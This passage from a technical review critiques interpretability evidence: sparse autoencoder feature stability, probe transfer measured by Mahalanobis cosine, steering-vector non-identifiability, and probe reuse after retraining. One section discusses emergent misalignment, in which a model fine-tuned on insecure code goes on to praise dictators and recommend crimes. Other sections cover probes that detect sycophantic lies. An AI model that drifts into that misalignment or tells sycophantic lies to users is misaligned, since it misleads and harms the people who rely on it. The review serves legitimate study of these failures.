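Their appendix defines these quantities but gives no chance level for GPT-2. The argument that gives k/d for raw overlap also gives an average transfer of r/d for a random r-dimensional subspace, regardless of the second run's features. At r = 498 this is again 0.65, so a high transfer at that rank would be weak evidence.

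Comparing the two curves is more informative. If each run had 768 random directions unrelated to the other run's, the leading 384 singular directions of one run would capture about 89 per cent of that run's squared length but only 50 per cent of the other's, leaving a wide gap between the curves. If the curves are as close as Gerasimov and colleagues describe, the unstable features from different runs are concentrated in similar parts of the space.

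The unstable features from different runs could span similar subspaces just because all the autoencoders reconstruct the same activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Two sets of arbitrary directions drawn from the activations would also share their leading singular directions. A null control would replace each run's unstable features with the same number of randomly chosen activations, centred and scaled to length one, and repeat the comparison. Another control would test whether one run's stable features account for another run's unstable features as well as its unstable features do.

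A classifier gives better evidence that the unstable features occupy their own region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to identify unstable features from their decoder columns. It did almost as well on another run as on its training run, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. However, a linear classifier separates features by which side of a boundary they fall on, and a subspace has no such side because it contains −u whenever it contains u. The classifier therefore shows that unstable features from different runs tend to point in a common direction, not that they span a common subspace.

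The remaining claim is that unstable features are less spread out than stable ones and probably tend to lie in the same broad region of activation space in every run. This is weaker than the claim that the runs produce different bases for one small subspace. According to the paper's limitations section, the evidence also does not prove that every unstable feature arises from an ambiguous basis.

### A synthetic model with a known subspace

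To check that an ambiguous basis could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of the 100 directions. TopK autoencoders with different seeds recovered the generic directions almost perfectly, but features from the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

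The features learned for the plane spanned more similar subspaces across seeds than a baseline of random features did. Chance overlap between two planes in 32 dimensions is only 0.06, so a shared plane can be detected.

The low reappearance rate is harder to explain by rotation within the plane. Two features match if the angle between them is below 46°, and only a few directions in a plane can all be farther apart than that. If each autoencoder had placed 20 features at random angles in the plane, any given feature would have had a match in another run more than 99 per cent of the time. Many of the learned features are probably mixtures of directions in the plane and directions outside it.

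Rotation is a more plausible explanation in a larger subspace. If about 1,600 features pointed in random directions in 498 dimensions, a feature's best match in another run would have a cosine of about 0.15. Even in a shared subspace of 30 dimensions, only about 1 per cent of such features would have a match. Chance overlap between two 30-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is 0.04, so agreement at that rank would be strong evidence for the claim. The left end of the transfer curve, with a chance line added, would show whether there is such agreement.

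Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, that Pythia-70m features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, and a random stable feature was more crowded than a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time. This is evidence against rotation within small, crowded regions as the main cause of instability. It does not refute Gerasimov and colleagues, since features spread over hundreds of dimensions need not have close neighbours.

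### Naming individual features

The name of an unstable feature describes only the autoencoder it came from, though researchers often name features after the text that activates them and treat those names as facts about the model. If a feature for words starting with "Tro" appears in only one of 96 autoencoders, researchers can fairly say that GPT-2's activations contain information about how words begin, but not that GPT-2 has a "Tro" feature, because other autoencoders describe the same activations about as well without it.

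A feature with an accurate explanation may still fail to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, whose explanation predicted its activity with 86.5 per cent accuracy. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a feature in the second dictionary that had an unrelated explanation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations of those features could also score highly, but few of the features were stable. Checking whether features reappear can therefore expose a failure that is not apparent from explanation scores.

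When features do match, the name probably carries over from one dictionary to the other. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. When they rotated one dictionary at random, no pair reached the 0.7 threshold. Features that are active on the same tokens can still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. It does not settle whether a feature that passes keeps its name in the other dictionary.

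Stability is also limited evidence. All three groups kept the training data in the same order across runs, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match. A feature can also reappear because every run has the same objective and k. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Someone who wants to name features can still rely less on a single seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. If training many autoencoders takes too much compute, the classifier that Lim and colleagues built from six statistics of a single run can at least flag the features whose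 names are least likely to hold under a different seed.

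## Probes, steering vectors and behaviour subspaces in language models

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. Researchers who have a specific property in mind, such as whether a statement is true, can instead fit a direction to labelled examples. This direction w is a linear probe, and its score for an activation h is wᵀh. Researchers can also change the model's behaviour by replacing h with h + αv, where v is a steering vector and α sets the strength.

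Researchers often compare two probes or two steering vectors by their cosine. They may take a high cosine as evidence that two behaviours share a mechanism, and a low one as evidence against this. But even within one model, the cosine ignores how much activations vary along each direction, which matters for probes, and how strongly later layers respond to each direction, which matters for steering vectors.

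### Predicting whether a probe transfers

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and tested each probe on the other kinds. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Most probes transferred well between factual, logical, fictional and ethical statements, but their AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Poor transfer from one kind of statement to another therefore doesn't show that the model has no direction that works for both kinds.

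The plain cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variance in how well they transferred. The Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by the covariance of the test data, explained 98 per cent. The gap is large because the activations effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. For example, two probes might have identical weights in the high-variance dimensions, with a squared length of 1, and unrelated weights in the low-variance ones, with a squared length of 3. Their plain cosine would be 1/4. If the low-variance dimensions have a ten-thousandth of the variance of the high-variance ones, the Mahalanobis cosine is above 0.999, and the two probes give almost the same scores.

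Ying and colleagues extended the test to three models and 24 datasets in their paper on the Mahalanobis cosine. The table gives R², the share of the variance in AUC that a straight line explains.

| Model and concept | Mahalanobis cosine | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
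| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At three other layers of the largest model, R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was between 0.96 and 0.99.

They also derived a formula that explains the straight line. Suppose the test data contain two equally common classes. Let δ be the difference between the class means and S the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. A probe w then has the signal-to-noise ratio

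s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀSw).

The best possible probe is w* = S⁻¹δ, known as Fisher's discriminant. Call its signal-to-noise ratio z. The covariance of all the data together is C = S + δδᵀ/4, where the second term comes from the distance between the classes. Multiplying out gives Cw* = (1 + z²/4)δ, so comparing w with w* under C amounts to comparing w with δ. The Mahalanobis cosine works out as

[s/√(4 + s²)] / [z/√(4 + z²)].

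This is the published formula, rearranged. For any probe, s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between its score and the class label, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the old probe's correlation with the label divided by the best probe's.

If the scores within each class are also Gaussian, the AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities level off as s grows, and the two curves bend in nearly the same way. When z is large, they stay close to a line with slope 1/√π, or 0.564:

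| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The line fits less well when the assumptions fail. On the truthfulness data, R² fell to 0.83 when Ying and colleagues used S instead of C, and to 0.79 when the reference probe was the difference between class means. In simulations, R² fell to 0.84 with unbalanced classes and 0.67 with poorly separated ones.

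The formula also makes the high R² less impressive as a prediction. Finding the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and the same examples are enough to measure the old probe's AUC directly. If the reference probe separates its training examples almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to the old probe's correlation with the new labels. In that case, the experiment compares two measures of one probe's performance on two halves of the same dataset.

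Overfitting probably inflated the measured values of z, which ranged from 22 to over 2,700. Even a true value of 22 would mean practically no errors, and one dataset supplied only 276 training examples in 8,192 dimensions, where almost any labelling is separable. The work is still a good reason not to infer much from a low plain cosine. Ying and colleagues suggest that future work look for a way to find the reference direction without labels, which would make the score useful for prediction too.

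A direction that predicts a property well may have little influence on the output. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse, even though that direction worked as a probe everywhere.

### Steering vectors with the same measured effect

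Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector, even when the model's weights and coordinates are fixed. To a first approximation, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v. No test of the outputs could then show which of these vectors represents a concept such as politeness.

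The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist. J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ has to satisfy the equation for every prompt. J also has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, and only a few thousand columns, so it can have full column rank.

Venkatesh and Kurapath infer a large null space from the activations instead. Over 200 prompts, activations varied appreciably in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in one model and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in the other. But 200 centred activations can't span more than 199 dimensions, and the later layers may respond strongly to a direction along which activations vary little. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in their limitations section that nobody has checked whether the directions along which activations vary little are the same as those that don't affect the later layers.

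The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, v was the mean difference in activation over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to v, and used classifiers to score the trait in responses to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 100 independent responses per vector, sampling noise alone would give about 0.11, so any real difference is probably small.

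The test could have detected a difference only if the perturbation was large enough relative to v. The perturbation had length 1, but v was not scaled to length 1. If v had length 10, for example, adding the perturbation would turn it by less than 6°, and similar behaviour would not be surprising.

An appendix describes a tougher test, in which the perturbations are as long as v and turn it by 45°. These changed the next-token logits by 54 to 105 per cent as much as v did. Perturbations in the null space would not have changed them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the perturbations changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. However, the replacement removes v as well as adding a new vector, so it moves the activation √2 times as far. If the later layers responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or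 0.71. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

Some of the other results also count against equivalence:

- In a test across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to extract the vector. The paper attributes this to variable classifier scores, but d already divides by the standard deviation.
- In a test with 50 random directions per trait, the average d exceeded the 0.2 threshold for three of the ten combinations of model and trait.
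- For sentiment in Llama, a second vector from principal component analysis had a cosine of −0.54 with v but a similar effect (d = 0.19). A vector that points partly backwards should partly reverse the effect if steering is roughly linear. The classifier may have detected little effect from either vector, and the tables of effect sizes never compare steered responses with unsteered ones.

A weaker version of the claim holds without a null space. Suppose a classifier gives each response a single trait score, and let g be the direction in activation space that raises this score fastest. To a first approximation, steering with v changes the score by αgᵀv. Changing v in any direction orthogonal to g leaves the score the same, and a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions of this kind. A random unit vector has a cosine of about 0.016 with g, so it can change the logits a lot while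 barely changing the trait score, which is roughly what Venkatesh and Kurapath observed.

Two vectors that make a model equally polite can therefore have almost any cosine, and may differ greatly in their other effects. Comparing Jv with Jv′ over many prompts would be more informative than comparing v with v′, because it weights directions by their effect on the output, just as the Mahalanobis cosine weights them by how much the activations vary.

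### A persona subspace and its baselines

Some researchers represent a behaviour by a subspace rather than a single direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does this to study why narrow fine-tuning can cause broad bad behaviour. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. According to the paper, the model already represents what kind of author it is writing as, and the bad examples shift this representation in every context.

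To find the representation before any such fine-tuning, the study ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response under two system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in activation had to come from the system prompt. Twelve prompt pairs and 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four leading directions in each domain formed its persona subspace. The study repeated the procedure with contrasts in topic and in writing style, such as formal against casual.

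The table shows the mean raw overlap between domains, where the chance overlap is 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

| Contrast | Raw overlap between domains | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 |

The paper presents the factor of 657 as evidence that the domains share a persona structure. But all three contrasts beat chance by a factor of several hundred, so the comparison with chance can't show that persona is special.

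Random subspaces are a weak baseline because they can point anywhere in 5,120 dimensions, while a language model's activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Every contrast in the study also involves changing a system prompt. If two of the four leading directions respond to almost any such change, the overlap between any two subspaces is at least 2/4, or 640 times chance, even if the other two directions have nothing in common. The persona prompts also used the same sentence with different descriptions inserted, which could raise the overlap further.

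Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found shared directions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each of five categories of refusal, including copyright and deception, with its own two-dimensional subspace. The raw overlaps between categories were high. After the researchers removed the two directions that best tracked the model's decision to refuse or comply, the overlaps ranged from low to high, so much of the original similarity had come from this decision, which all the categories share.

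A label permutation test compares one contrast with another instead of with random directions. The persona study pooled the four persona subspaces with the four style subspaces, reassigned the labels at random and recalculated the difference in overlap. The p-value for persona being more widely shared than style was 0.9885, so nearly every relabelling favoured persona more than the true labels did. This is evidence that style is more widely shared. The reported p-value for persona being more widely shared than topic was 0.0017. Eight subspaces can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so this value is best taken as about 1 in 70.

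According to the paper, a formal register looks much the same in medicine and in code, so style would score highly whatever the model had learned about authors. The objection is fair, but the contrast between a reckless and a cautious writer may also look much the same in every domain, and a random-subspace baseline can't rule that out either.

To test whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace, the study combined the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each contrast. The persona core had an overlap of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, both below the preset limit of 0.30. This is better evidence that persona differs from style, although 0.182 is still over 100 times chance. The paper also compares 0.182 with the much higher overlap of 0.513 between persona subspaces from different domains, but those single-domain subspaces have four dimensions,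 while the cores have eight. It would be fairer to compare persona in one domain with style in another, using four dimensions for each.

Elsewhere, the study used a baseline that accounts for the model's own structure. It compared how three models, separately fine-tuned on bad advice, had shifted their activations. After removing a component common to all three, it found a similarity of 0.90 between the shifts. This is far above both the nominal chance value of 0.014 and the 0.11 produced by random changes of matching size to the same model. Against the nominal value alone, a similarity of 0.11 would have looked like eight times chance, even though random changes produce the same similarity.

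### What interventions add

Even a well-measured overlap doesn't establish what a subspace does. When Sharma and colleagues removed one category's subspace, the model's decisions about other categories often changed too, but the overlap between the subspaces did not reliably predict by how much. The effects were also asymmetric, which overlap cannot capture because it is the same in both directions.

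The persona study therefore intervened on the subspace directly, using versions extracted at three layers:

| Intervention | Misaligned responses | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| Same, with the subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add the subspace to the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% | 0% |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, compared with none for a random subspace.

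These results are much stronger evidence that the subspace matters for misalignment than the overlap is. The result of adding the subspace is particularly informative, because the rate of misalignment rose steadily with the dose while at least 98 per cent of responses remained coherent. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The removal result is harder to interpret. The control removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions but, as the paper acknowledges, not the same share of the activation's squared length. A random four-dimensional subspace holds 0.08 per cent of it on average, and a subspace found from the model's own activity probably holds far more. Removing the style subspace would have been a more demanding test. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, with adherence falling from 0.902 to 0, so it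 may have removed the ability to imitate a bad adviser at all rather than specifically the link between narrow and broad misbehaviour. All of the experiments used a single model.

### Reusing a probe after retraining

Retraining a model can shift the direction that an existing probe reads. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this shift and its effect on probe accuracy. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos then tested each probe, without retraining it, on two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1.

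The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 requests from other sources, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The formula for AUC shows why a rotation of this size can lower AUC so little. If the spread within each class stays the same, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. With s = 2.5, the AUC is 0.96, and a 30° rotation lowers it only to 0.94. In the reasoning models, the rotation alone would have left 82 to 86 per cent of the separation, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Part of the rotation was probably towards directions in which the activations hardly vary. Tsatsos also found that directions for 38 unrelated properties rotated about as far in the reasoning models, and that the size of the rotation did not predict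 the change in AUC.

All the successors started from the base model's weights. Using the probe on a model trained from scratch with a new seed would first require fitting a map between that model's activations and the base model's.

A probe can also keep a stable AUC while detecting the wrong property. On the similarly worded requests, Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On the other requests, the advantage shrank to as little as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Reusing a probe can carry such a fault into the next model. AUC also depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it would not reveal a shift that puts many more requests above the old threshold.

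Retraining can also affect some uses of a probe more than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in two base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Each probe was trained on the model it was tested on, so the decline came from a change in how the two kinds of falsehood relate, and refitting the probe on ordinary truths would not have prevented it.

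The model's own answers are not a reliable check on the probe, which may still be right when the two disagree after retraining. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added to a model's fine-tuning data 2,000 labelled judgments of whether news texts came from a human or an AI. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became systematically wrong on chat messages, while results from probes on the texts themselves changed little.

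Anyone reusing a probe on a new model should therefore test it on labelled examples run through that model, including every kind of case the probe has to catch, and set the threshold again. Fitting a new direction and computing its cosine with the old one requires the same labels and gives a less useful answer.
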